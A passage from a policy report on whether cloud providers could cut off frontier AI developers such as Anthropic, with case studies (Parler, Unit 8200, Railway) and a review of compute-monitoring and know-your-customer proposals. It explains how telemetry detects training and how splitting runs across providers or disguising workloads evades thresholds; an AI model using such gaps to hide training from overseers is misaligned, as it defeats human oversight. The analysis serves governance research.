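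Those grounds would clearly cover a model that was breaking into other companies' systems from Amazon's machines. They fit less well if a tester had shown only that a model could do so. The wording is loose enough that Amazon might argue that training or storing such a model was itself a security risk to third parties. The customer would answer that training harms nobody until the model is released, is stolen or escapes its developer's control. Amazon would decide first, with no duty to consult an outside expert.

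Google's standard terms from the same period allowed immediate suspension on narrower grounds, mainly threats to Google's own network and other customers, suspected unauthorised access and legal requirements. If a customer breached the acceptable use policy, Google would normally ask it to correct the problem and could suspend it if it had not done so within 24 hours. But Google could immediately suspend a customer for "High Risk Activities", which it defined as uses that could reasonably be expected to lead to death, injury or damage to property or the environment. Its examples included nuclear facilities and weaponry. Google could try to apply this rule to a dangerous AI model, though the drafters seem to have had more familiar hazards in mind.

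Microsoft could suspend a customer that broke its acceptable use policy, and could do so without advance notice if it reasonably believed it had to act immediately. It promised to suspend only as much of the service as necessary. That limit works when a provider can isolate one dangerous workload, but is less helpful when the provider can see only that a customer is using thousands of chips.

Some standard terms could thus let a provider cut off a customer that endangers the public, usually under a clause written for hacking, illegality or hazardous equipment. A small laboratory on such terms is quite exposed to losing its compute. AWS could also end its standard agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, a third of the notice that SpaceX must give Anthropic.

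Anthropic's position is different because a customer that commits $110 billion negotiates its own contract. Anthropic's lawyers may have narrowed the grounds for suspension, required senior executives to talk first or secured more time to fix a problem. They may equally have accepted the standard suspension clause and bargained over price. The full contracts are not public, and the reported rule on serious breach covers only cancellation, so it isn't known how quickly Amazon, Google or Microsoft could suspend Anthropic, or whether Anthropic would have to keep paying while suspended.

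### What a cutoff would cost each company

SpaceX appears to have become heavily dependent on revenue from Anthropic. Its third-quarter filing attributed 34.5% of its revenue to an unnamed "Customer B". That share was up from 19.5% in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed source, identified the customer as Anthropic, Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) reports. Anthropic declined to comment.

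Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) puts SpaceX's third-quarter revenue at $14.58 billion, so Customer B paid it about $5 billion. That is roughly two-thirds of the $7.56 billion that Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* gives for SpaceX's AI division. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, more than all of SpaceX's businesses earned in the second quarter of 2026.

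Those sums give SpaceX a strong reason to ignore a safety warning, but that reason may be weaker than the sums suggest, because SpaceX would still have the chips if Anthropic left and could rent them to someone else. Its finance chief said in October that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices, IBTimes UK reports. SpaceX could afford to lose a customer while demand stays that high, but Anthropic would be much harder to replace if the market for rented chips weakened.

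Anthropic depends on SpaceX more than SpaceX's share of its long-term commitments suggests. The $120.5 billion is about 13% of the $900.9 billion in commitments that Anthropic disclosed on 10 November, but many of those commitments run for years beyond the SpaceX agreements. According to Infobae, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing capacity in the second quarter of 2026. It expects to pay SpaceX alone much more than that each quarter once all the machines arrive. If SpaceX left in spring 2027, Anthropic would have to replace a large share of its working capacity while competing with others for the same chips.

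Amazon and Google have more to lose because they invest in Anthropic and sell its models. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, or about $2.16 billion, through the two companies' cloud platforms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That share was 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Reuters calculated that the platforms collected about 16 cents for every dollar of those sales in 2025.

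A cloud provider could stop those sales without cutting off Anthropic's compute, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 from Bedrock showed. The cloud platforms were also responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that Anthropic's customers owed it at the end of 2025. Anthropic contracts directly with those customers, so it could try to move them to its own service. But it has warned investors that disputes or delays in collection could hurt its cash flow.

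If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose rent and sales fees and reduce the value of its Anthropic shares. The shares that Google and Amazon receive carry no votes, according to Mowshowitz, so neither company can vote for safer conduct. They can press for it in private or threaten to withhold services. For now, both companies gain a great deal from Anthropic's growth, which makes them more likely to act too late than too soon.

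### Safety as a pretext

A supplier that competes with its customer could also withdraw compute too soon, using safety as an excuse to weaken a rival. This worry is strongest for SpaceX, which trains the competing model Grok and has told investors that it may want the capacity back. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has publicly called Anthropic evil. SpaceX seems to benefit from Anthropic's success mainly through the rent it collects, which another customer might pay instead.

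After the lock-ins end, however, SpaceX can exit by giving 90 days' notice, without explaining its motives. Claiming a danger to humanity would then make sense only if it wanted to protect its reputation, or if a clause let it skip the notice period. A harm clause with no definition and no outside judge would therefore be most tempting to misuse when the ordinary exit was closed or too slow, which is also when it would be most useful in a real emergency.

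Even an honest judgement by SpaceX would be hard to accept as neutral. Hajdari reports that early in 2026 Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, as well as images of minors, and that regulators on three continents opened investigations. SpaceX would have to explain why harm from Anthropic's AI justified taking away Anthropic's compute when harm from Grok had not led SpaceX to give up its own. A cutoff would be more credible if SpaceX applied a written test to every model on its machines, including Grok, or if someone who stood to gain nothing from the cutoff made the assessment.

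If Amazon, Google or Microsoft wanted to hurt Anthropic by cutting it off, it would need to find a serious breach or rely on its power to suspend service. It would be easier to give Anthropic less help than it hoped for. The cloud companies see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warned in the prospectus seen by Reuters that this could influence how they allocate capacity and how hard they try to sell its models. A provider could reduce Anthropic's capacity or put less effort into selling its models for competitive reasons, without announcing a cutoff or having to justify one on safety grounds.

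## Cloud companies that cut off customers

SpaceX has claimed a right to take compute back from a customer whose AI harms humanity, but it isn't known to have used that right. Amazon and Microsoft have both cut off services to customers because of harm to other people. Amazon took the social network Parler offline in January 2021, and in September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the services that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using. Neither customer was a frontier AI developer, but in both cases the cloud company had to decide what to do about outsiders' evidence against a paying customer.

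### Amazon and Parler, January 2021

Parler presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and removed as few posts as it could. It had rented servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) since 2018. Amazon later told two members of Congress that members of the public began reporting violent posts on Parler to it in November 2020 (AWS, *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension*, 2021). Amazon employees compared the posts with the company's acceptable use policy, which barred content that might harm others. They needed no special access because the posts were public.

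On 17 November the team sent Parler two examples and asked whether such posts broke Parler's own rules. Over the next seven weeks it sent more than 100 others, according to AWS's court filing, *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021). These included calls to assassinate politicians, shoot police officers and kill Black and Jewish people. Amazon said Parler had removed some of the posts late, or only after several reminders.

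Parler gave a different account. Its policy chief, Amy Peikoff, told the court in *Declaration of Amy Peikoff* (2021) that Amazon had sent no specific examples between 19 December and 8 January. She also quoted a 16 December email in which an AWS account manager said of the abuse reports that he was "definitely in this journey with you". Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said he had thought Amazon wanted to sell Parler more services.

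On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Amazon spoke to Parler's executives on 8 and 9 January and learned that Parler had a backlog of 26,000 reported posts, which it planned to clear mainly with volunteers. Amazon didn't believe this would work. On 9 January it told Parler that it would suspend the site at 11:59 p.m. the next day, 54 days after Amazon sent the first examples.

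The riot probably mattered more to the decision than the number of posts, and Amazon seems unlikely to have taken so large a site offline that week because of the posts alone. AWS told Congress that it had followed its ordinary review process and consulted nobody outside the company, but it also named the riot and the threats around the coming inauguration as part of the context. BuzzFeed News reported that employees had complained internally about Parler and that thousands of people had signed a petition for its removal. Amazon had millions of customers but acted against content on only about 75 accounts in 2020, excluding spam, malware and phishing. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a legal commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that hosting companies enforce such rules selectively and that news and public relations plainly influenced this decision.

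Parler sued on 11 January to make Amazon restore its service. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order this on 21 January in her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Parler mainly argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. Rothstein noted that the next clause let Amazon terminate immediately if it had the right to suspend Parler, which it had if it determined that Parler was in breach. Parler did not deny that the posts broke the rules. It also accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter to remove a competitor, but offered no evidence that the two had discussed it. Rothstein accepted that the harm to Parler might be irreparable, though Parler had conceded that damages could make up for much of it. She rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making Amazon host incitement to violence.

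Her ruling gives cloud companies only limited help, because she was deciding only whether Parler was likely to win, and Parler had conceded the facts that mattered most. Amazon had also argued that calls for violence were a "security risk" to third parties, one of the grounds for suspension in its contract. That reading would be useful to a provider worried about a dangerous AI model, because it extends the clause from computer security to physical harm. But Rothstein relied on Parler's breach and didn't rule on that argument. Parler dropped the federal case in March, PYMNTS reported, and later got a judge's approval to have its complaint heard in a county court, according to The Chronicle.

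Amazon says it suspended only the services that made Parler available to the public. It kept the account open, preserved Parler's data and offered to help with the move, but the site still went offline for its users. Matze had predicted less than 12 hours of downtime. He later said that recovery would be hard because the site had depended so much on Amazon's engineering and because the suspension had deterred other suppliers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*.

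Six other hosts turned Parler down. It came back in mid-February, about five weeks after the suspension, with the help of SkySilk, a little-known Los Angeles company with fewer than 50 staff. SkySilk's chief executive said in LAist's *Why SkySilk Came Out of Nowhere To Save Parler After Capitol Riot* that he took Parler on because he thought big technology companies had too much power. He admitted that the attention was also good for business.

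### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit, 2025

Microsoft had far less evidence than Amazon, because it wouldn't look at what its customer had stored. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The agency had reportedly collected them through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank.

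Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli military's use of its technology once. That May, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and had found no evidence that the military had used Azure to harm people or had broken its terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or the Israeli government's cloud operations, which ran with other providers.

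On 15 August Microsoft said that *The Guardian* had raised "additional and precise allegations", and announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. It also said that its standard terms prohibited using Azure to store data from mass surveillance of civilians. If the allegations were true, Microsoft would therefore have a contractual reason to act.

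In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the reviewers had worked from the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They never opened the unit's files. The records supported parts of *The Guardian*'s account and included information on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of Microsoft's AI services. Billing records can show how much a customer stores and where, but not whether the files are phone calls. Emails might contain more detail, though Smith didn't describe any that did. He thanked *The Guardian* and said that its sources outside the company had information Microsoft could not reach because of its privacy commitments to customers.

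Microsoft announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of its services to the unit, 50 days after the article appeared. Its review was still under way, and Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), based on a Reuters report, describes the evidence as preliminary. Microsoft had also faced staff protests over its work with Israel, after which a dozen employees were fired or arrested, according to The New Arab.

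Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions belonging to Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services, and continued to provide cybersecurity to Israel. It could limit the cutoff this way because it knew which subscriptions were involved. A cloud provider could target an AI developer's riskiest training with similar ease if the developer ran it under a separate subscription, but this would be harder if the developer mixed all its work together.

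The unit may have switched to another cloud provider. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that it planned to move the data to AWS, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper, so it's unclear whether the move took place. If it did, Microsoft ended only its own part in the surveillance.

### A mistaken suspension by Google

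Amazon and Microsoft took weeks to decide, but in May 2026 an automated system at Google Cloud mistakenly suspended Railway, a company that runs other companies' software, without warning. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Railway has more than three million users and around 10 million hosted services. Railway says it spends over $10 million with Google, according to *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (Sharwood, 2026).

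According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google's system wrongly suspended Railway's account on 19 May during a sweep that affected many customers. Railway filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 UTC and regained access at 22:29. But the suspension had stopped every machine Railway rented from Google and made the disks inaccessible, so engineers had to restore the disks, then the network, then the software that depended on both. The outage lasted about eight hours.

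Railway also had machines at AWS and in its own facilities, and these kept running throughout. After about an hour users couldn't reach them either, because the directory Railway's network used to route traffic was on Google's machines. Railway had spread its work over several providers, as Anthropic does, but everything still depended on that directory, which was kept in one place.

TechRadar says Google suspended Railway's account after suspicious activity, but Railway's report mentions none. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ published *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). Railway said it would keep Google only as a backup, and one of Railway's customers made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

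Mistakenly cutting off an AI developer would do similar damage to its public service, and restoring the account would not undo it at once. The developer would also learn to depend less on any one supplier, which is sensible but would make a later, justified cutoff less effective.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The three big cloud companies also had a reason to drop Anthropic itself. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on 27 February President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The Pentagon sent Anthropic formal notice the following week. Federal rules define such a risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage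 or subvert a system. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon was widely criticized for applying a rule meant for foreign adversaries.

*Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all kept Anthropic's models on sale outside defence work. The Decoder lists the services, including Amazon's GovCloud, which serves government customers. No report describes any of the three companies withdrawing compute from Anthropic over the designation.

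Their stated reason was legal. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could sell Claude to everyone except the Pentagon and keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Google said it read the designation the same way. Amodei argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of a military contract. He said the law required the Pentagon to choose the least restrictive means of protecting its supply chain, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026).

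All these companies stood to gain from a narrow reading of the Pentagon ban. Google was a major investor in Anthropic and had put in another $1 billion in January 2025, according to Republic World's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft Back Anthropic AI for Civilian Use Despite Pentagon Ban*. Some defence contractors were more cautious and told their staff to switch to other AI products.

The dispute was a poor test of how the cloud companies would treat a safety warning, because it concerned the military's use of Claude and nobody had presented evidence that the model was dangerous. It does suggest that they won't do more than the law requires in response to an official accusation. AWS withdrew Fable 5 in June only after the government imposed export controls.

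### Why a frontier developer would be harder to cut off

Amazon and Microsoft each acted without a court order or an official finding, and Microsoft acted against part of a government's military. So cloud companies are sometimes willing to cut off a customer for the sake of other people. But both cases were prominent news, and employees at both companies were demanding action. A provider would face no such pressure if a testing laboratory sent it results in confidence. Amazon's count of 75 accounts in a year suggests that providers seldom act on private warnings, though it's possible that they often do and nobody hears about it.

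Both customers had also broken an existing rule in their terms. Amazon banned harmful content and Microsoft banned mass surveillance. Standard cloud terms do not clearly ban building a dangerous AI model. Unlike Parler, a frontier developer would contest the breach, and probably the evidence too.

The evidence would be harder for a provider to check. Business records could confirm that a customer was renting thousands of chips, much as they confirmed the use of storage for Microsoft, but they wouldn't show what the resulting model could do. Amazon could test Fable 5 because the model was on sale. To test an unreleased model, it would need the developer's cooperation or would have to open the customer's files, which Microsoft refused to do even when the allegation was mass surveillance. The provider would therefore have to rely on somebody else's account of the danger, even more than Microsoft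 relied on *The Guardian*.

Railway's $10 million or so is tiny beside the $111 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with Google. It's hard to imagine an automated sweep shutting down an account of that size before a human noticed. The size of the account therefore lowers the risk of a mistaken cutoff, but it also means that senior executives would consider the lost revenue before approving a deliberate one. Nothing in the Parler case suggests that Amazon faced a loss of this kind.

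A judge might also see a frontier developer differently from Parler. Rothstein refused Parler an injunction partly because she weighed a danger to the public against what was mainly a loss of money. Anthropic could point to hundreds of thousands of business customers who would lose a service they use every day, and it would bring experts to testify that the danger was small. A judge who could not resolve that dispute in ten days might order the provider to keep the machines on until trial.

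Parler and Unit 8200 could both look for other providers. Parler's search was hard because six hosts refused it, and Peikoff said that suppliers had been afraid of being blacklisted themselves. A public cutoff of an AI developer might scare off other suppliers in the same way. This seems less likely with Anthropic, because its other large providers already have contracts with it and some own shares in it, which would give them financial reasons to conclude that the evidence against it was weak.

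A small AI laboratory that rents from one provider is in a position more like Parler's, but would find it harder to replace that provider. A provider with fewer than 50 people could put a social network back online, but it would be unlikely to have enough specialised chips for a large training run. The laboratory would need another big provider to accept it, and that provider would want to know why the laboratory had lost its previous one.

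## The proposal to make cloud providers intermediaries for AI regulators

Amazon had to decide for itself whether to cut off Parler, and Microsoft had to do the same with Unit 8200. For frontier AI, researchers have proposed that a government write the rules instead and cloud providers help apply them. Heim and colleagues set out the fullest version in March 2024, which would give providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers say about their work, and enforcing rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some board.

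Such a scheme would give providers several parts of a mandate that they now lack. However, it relies mainly on how much compute a customer uses. A provider can measure that fairly well, but would find it much harder to tell whether the resulting model is dangerous.

### The know-your-customer proposal

Egan and Heim, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, had already proposed one part of the scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The 2023 paper started from a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them through the cloud. Egan and Heim preferred monitoring to a ban because a provider can switch off rented compute at any time, whereas a government can't recall an exported chip.

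Their scheme would cover only customers that used more than a set amount of compute. They suggested starting with the amount OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so that only a handful of developers would be covered. The provider would find out who owned and ran the customer's company, check the answers against government registers, ask what the compute was for, and keep records. It would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile to a new unit in the US Department of Commerce. Warning signs might include ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for far more compute than the leading models needed. The government could then order the provider to pause or stop the service.

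A customer's total builds up over months, so Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

Most of the proposal comes from banking. Besides reporting suspicious transactions, US banks must identify their customers and the people who ultimately own them, and scrutinize riskier customers more closely. These rules have had problems that a similar scheme for cloud providers could face. Banks largely ignored the reporting rules from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers then began splitting large transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Compliance is also expensive, and US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting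 financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a compute scheme to cost much less because it would cover so few companies.

The comparison with banks has two weaknesses. A bank handles the money that the law is concerned with and sees how much moves and between whom, while a cloud provider sees that a customer is using its machines but not what the customer is making. Money laundering is also a legally defined crime, whereas providers have no agreed definition of a dangerous model to apply.

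### What a provider would do in each role

As a securer, the provider would protect its buildings, hardware and networks to stop anyone from stealing a model's weights or sabotaging the machines. This requires knowledge of its own systems but not of the customer's model. It would pass little to a regulator beyond evidence that it met a security standard. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that ordinary cloud security, combined with good practice by the customer, would stop most opportunistic attackers but not state-backed hackers. Theft also matters for cutoffs, because cutting off a developer doesn't stop others from using a stolen copy of its model.

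As a record keeper, the provider would record each large customer's identity, the chips it rented and the hours it used them. Providers already hold most of this information for billing. The records would normally stay with the provider until a regulator used a legal power to ask for them, for example to trace who had trained a model that caused an accident. The regulator could also require automatic reports of very large training runs, and collect anonymous totals to follow trends in the industry.

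Verifying what developers tell the government takes a provider more work. If a developer said it had trained several small models instead of one large model that it would have to report, the provider would compare that claim with technical data on how its chips had been running. If the two didn't match, the provider would ask the developer to explain and could refer the case to the regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider might report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which is close to the standard for US banks.

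As an enforcer, the provider would refuse, slow or cut off a customer's compute, and tell the regulator about the violation and its own response. It might decline to start a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government, or stop a run that exceeded the approved amount of compute. The provider would need a rule for when to act and information that a customer had broken it. That information could come from its own checks or from an outside source, such as a law enforcement agency.

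The enforcement role could therefore make third-party findings more useful. A testing laboratory could take evidence of danger to the regulator, which would judge it and instruct the provider. The provider wouldn't need staff who could assess AI systems, and would find it harder to use safety as an excuse to hurt a rival. But the regulator would need the legal power to give such an order. Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority in 2024 to make a provider stop a training run because someone might later misuse the model. They called for new legislation, formal channels between providers and regulators, and a way for developers to appeal. They did not say whether the law should protect a provider that cut off a customer by mistake.

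### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

| What the provider can observe | What it indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | The most compute the customer can have used | Whether it went into one job or many |
| Size and wiring of the cluster | Whether the chips could work together on one large training run | Whether they did |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines are sharing a job | What the model is learning |
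| Power use and chip activity | Whether the chips are probably training a model or serving a finished one | What the model can do |

The billing records in the first row are very hard for a customer to falsify. The other measurements are less certain, but six providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such data to improve their service. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little communication with the internet.

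Training also uses more energy than serving a model. When a model answers a question, data passes through it once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents an automatic classifier based on this and other differences. It takes nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, and does not read the customer's code or data.

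Over 1,404 test runs, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It mistook about 3% of other jobs for training. That rate would produce many false alarms across all of a provider's customers, but a manageable number among the few that rent thousands of chips. The classifier was considerably less accurate on the hardest cases, in which the researchers had disguised training as something else. The tests also used at most eight chips at a time, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a frontier cluster.

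A single power meter for a whole data centre might also detect training. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, roughly once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. In simulated data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found at least 96% of undisguised training runs this way, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They stress that the meter "detects a periodic schedule, not training itself", so other work with a similar rhythm would be detected too.

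These methods work best for verification when the customer has first declared what it is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current flowing into a chip matches the declared work. Such a check could expose a customer that said it was serving a model while training one, but it would not help if a customer truthfully declared a training run that produced a dangerous model.

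None of these measurements shows what a model can do, what it is for or how it performed in safety tests. Heim and colleagues think developers might be able to prove these things with confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to keep code and data private. For example, a developer might prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, without revealing the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar checks. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. Even a proven result would tell a regulator little if the test was easy, and a developer could choose an easy test unless the regulator specified which one to run.

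### Counting a run of 10^26 operations

A worked example shows how far billing records can take a provider. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Suppose that a developer carries out a run of exactly that size, and that each of its chips sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The rate is an assumption, and the run then needs:

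10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

On 20,000 chips, that takes about 145 days. A provider could easily see this from its invoices. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would get its first warning after about 72 days and its second after about 116.

The number of chip-hours needed for 10^26 operations depends heavily on how much of their capacity the chips use. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of this size would take 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days at 34% of capacity. That is about 130 million chip-hours, nearly twice the earlier figure of 69 million. A provider that had billed a customer for 69 million chip-hours couldn't tell from the bill alone whether the customer had performed 10^26 operations or about half that number. It would need data on chip activity to narrow the range.

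The bill also gives only an upper limit on the compute that went into any one model. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim note that the whole process may use two to four times as much compute as the final run. Serving customers uses a lot more. A company as large as Anthropic could pass 69 million chip-hours without training anything, so the total is of little use until the provider separates training from other work.

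If each provider keeps its own count, splitting a run between providers can keep every count below the threshold. Two providers that each host half would count about 35 million chip-hours each. If three each host a third, none would get even the 50% warning. A developer might divide its work this way for ordinary reasons. Anthropic, for example, already rents from several providers. In 2024 a large training run needed its chips close together, which limited the problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that newer training methods make splitting more feasible, and that providers would struggle to detect it without sharing information.

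Heim and colleagues reply that few providers have enough chips for a developer to hide a training run by splitting it among them. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so hiding a run of 10^27 operations under a threshold of 10^26 would take more than ten providers. This is a good answer for runs far above the threshold, but two providers would be enough to hide a run less than twice the threshold, like the one in the example. A rule based on cluster size would help more, because a provider would notice a customer using 10,000 chips at once, whatever the customer's total compute.

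Seferis and Fist are also fairly optimistic about catching developers that split their work, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on whether each provider can recognise training on its own machines. Someone would also have to combine the providers' compute counts. Antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing customer information, and Egan and Heim wanted the US government to publish guidance on this. The regulator could combine the counts itself, but it would then need reports on customers well below the threshold.

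Developers that own their data centres are a bigger problem. If a developer trains on its own chips, as SpaceX says it does with Grok 5, there is no separate cloud provider to measure how much compute it uses. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply compute to themselves, but SpaceX would then be checking its own claims and enforcing the rules against itself. Google is in the same position when it trains its models. Amazon has a weaker conflict of interest because it owns part of Anthropic.

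Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a developer and its provider have strong incentives to collude in these cases, and recommend outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and, where necessary, direct inspections. These measures could work, but the regulator would then be doing most of the job the proposal gives to an independent provider. A power meter of the kind Kimpson and colleagues studied might help, since the operator would not control it.

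### Whether scale is a guide to danger

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts that reporting compute reduces risk only if compute is a good proxy for risk. The argument for using it is that new abilities and the dangers they bring tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A compute threshold can therefore identify the developers whose models most need testing, even though it can't predict which models will fail.

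The proposal will miss some dangers. Egan and Heim concede that some specialised models need little compute yet raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They would leave these models to other safeguards, because a compute threshold low enough to catch them would also cover too many harmless projects. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), goes further and calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

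A compute threshold also gives regulators little information about the models above it. It could not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. No record of chip-hours would have revealed the jailbreak that Amazon found.

Counting only training compute leaves another gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing threshold rules and found that none attached a duty to inference, which means running a finished model. But a model can often give better answers by doing more computation on each one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it, though many of the techniques stop helping after a point. It suggests a second threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models that developers have adapted to benefit from extra computation. On the assumptions in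 the worked example, a customer could reach that figure with 200 chips in 145 days, so providers would have many more customers to check.

*Beyond Training* still considers thresholds useful for identifying models that may be highly capable. That seems the right use for them, because a very large training run is a good reason to ask a developer for its test results but not to cut the developer off.

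### Privacy, relocation and outdated thresholds

Customers may object that the scheme makes cloud companies spy on them. Heim and colleagues answer that it would mostly use information that providers already have, and would cover a few large companies, whose data has less protection under privacy law than individuals' data. They admit that some technical measurements could still expose details of a customer's data. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, sees serious constitutional concerns if the US government demands access to encrypted data or requires companies to build ways of decrypting it. A scheme based on billing records would avoid most of these concerns. The privacy objection becomes much stronger if a regulator wants providers to find out what a model can do, since that may mean opening the customer's files.

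Developers might also move their work to countries with looser rules. In 2024 this would have been difficult, because a few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, controlled most of the data centres outside China that could train large models. US rules could therefore have a wide effect abroad at first. Over time, strict rules in one country would encourage customers to look elsewhere and competitors to build data centres for them.

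Heim and colleagues propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and names countries that fail to meet them. The United States and its allies could also refuse advanced chips to countries that didn't take part. Heim and colleagues warn that this could hurt the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead in chips. Governments also have less reason to cooperate than they do over money laundering, since some don't accept that AI is dangerous and may want to attract developers.

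A fixed threshold will also become outdated as developers learn to do more with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a developer that needed 20,000 chips for 145 days could match the result a year later, in the same time, with between about 330 and 6,700 chips. A regulator could probably keep up with the slower rate by lowering the threshold every year, but at the faster rate it would soon have to monitor thousands of ordinary customers.

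Egan and Heim expected this problem and wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly. They thought it might sometimes rise if society became better at coping with powerful models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes halving the US threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations for developers that save compute by expanding an earlier model.

Regular reviews would work best for the most advanced models, because the first developer to reach a new level of ability will probably still need a very large cluster. They would be less effective for developers who later reach that level with less computing power. *The Closing Window* warns that a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and its owner wouldn't need a cloud provider.

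## Laws that would have bound cloud providers

Since January 2024, California's legislature and the US government have each drafted rules that would give cloud providers roles like those Heim and colleagues proposed. The drafts differ on who is bound, what triggers the duty, what a provider must find out, whether it must ever cut off a customer, and who makes that decision. California's bill came closest to using suppliers as a safeguard against dangerous models, but the governor vetoed it. Only one of these texts is now in force as a binding rule on data centres. It dates from November 2026 and covers Chinese companies' access to chips, regardless of how dangerous the models they train are.

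### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in August 2024. Most of it concerned developers of "covered models", chiefly those that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute to train. A shorter provision would have bound anyone who operated a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have needed written procedures to "assess whether a prospective customer intends to utilize the computing cluster" for that purpose. An analysis for the California State Assembly called these know-your-customer requirements and added that operators would have to be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model.

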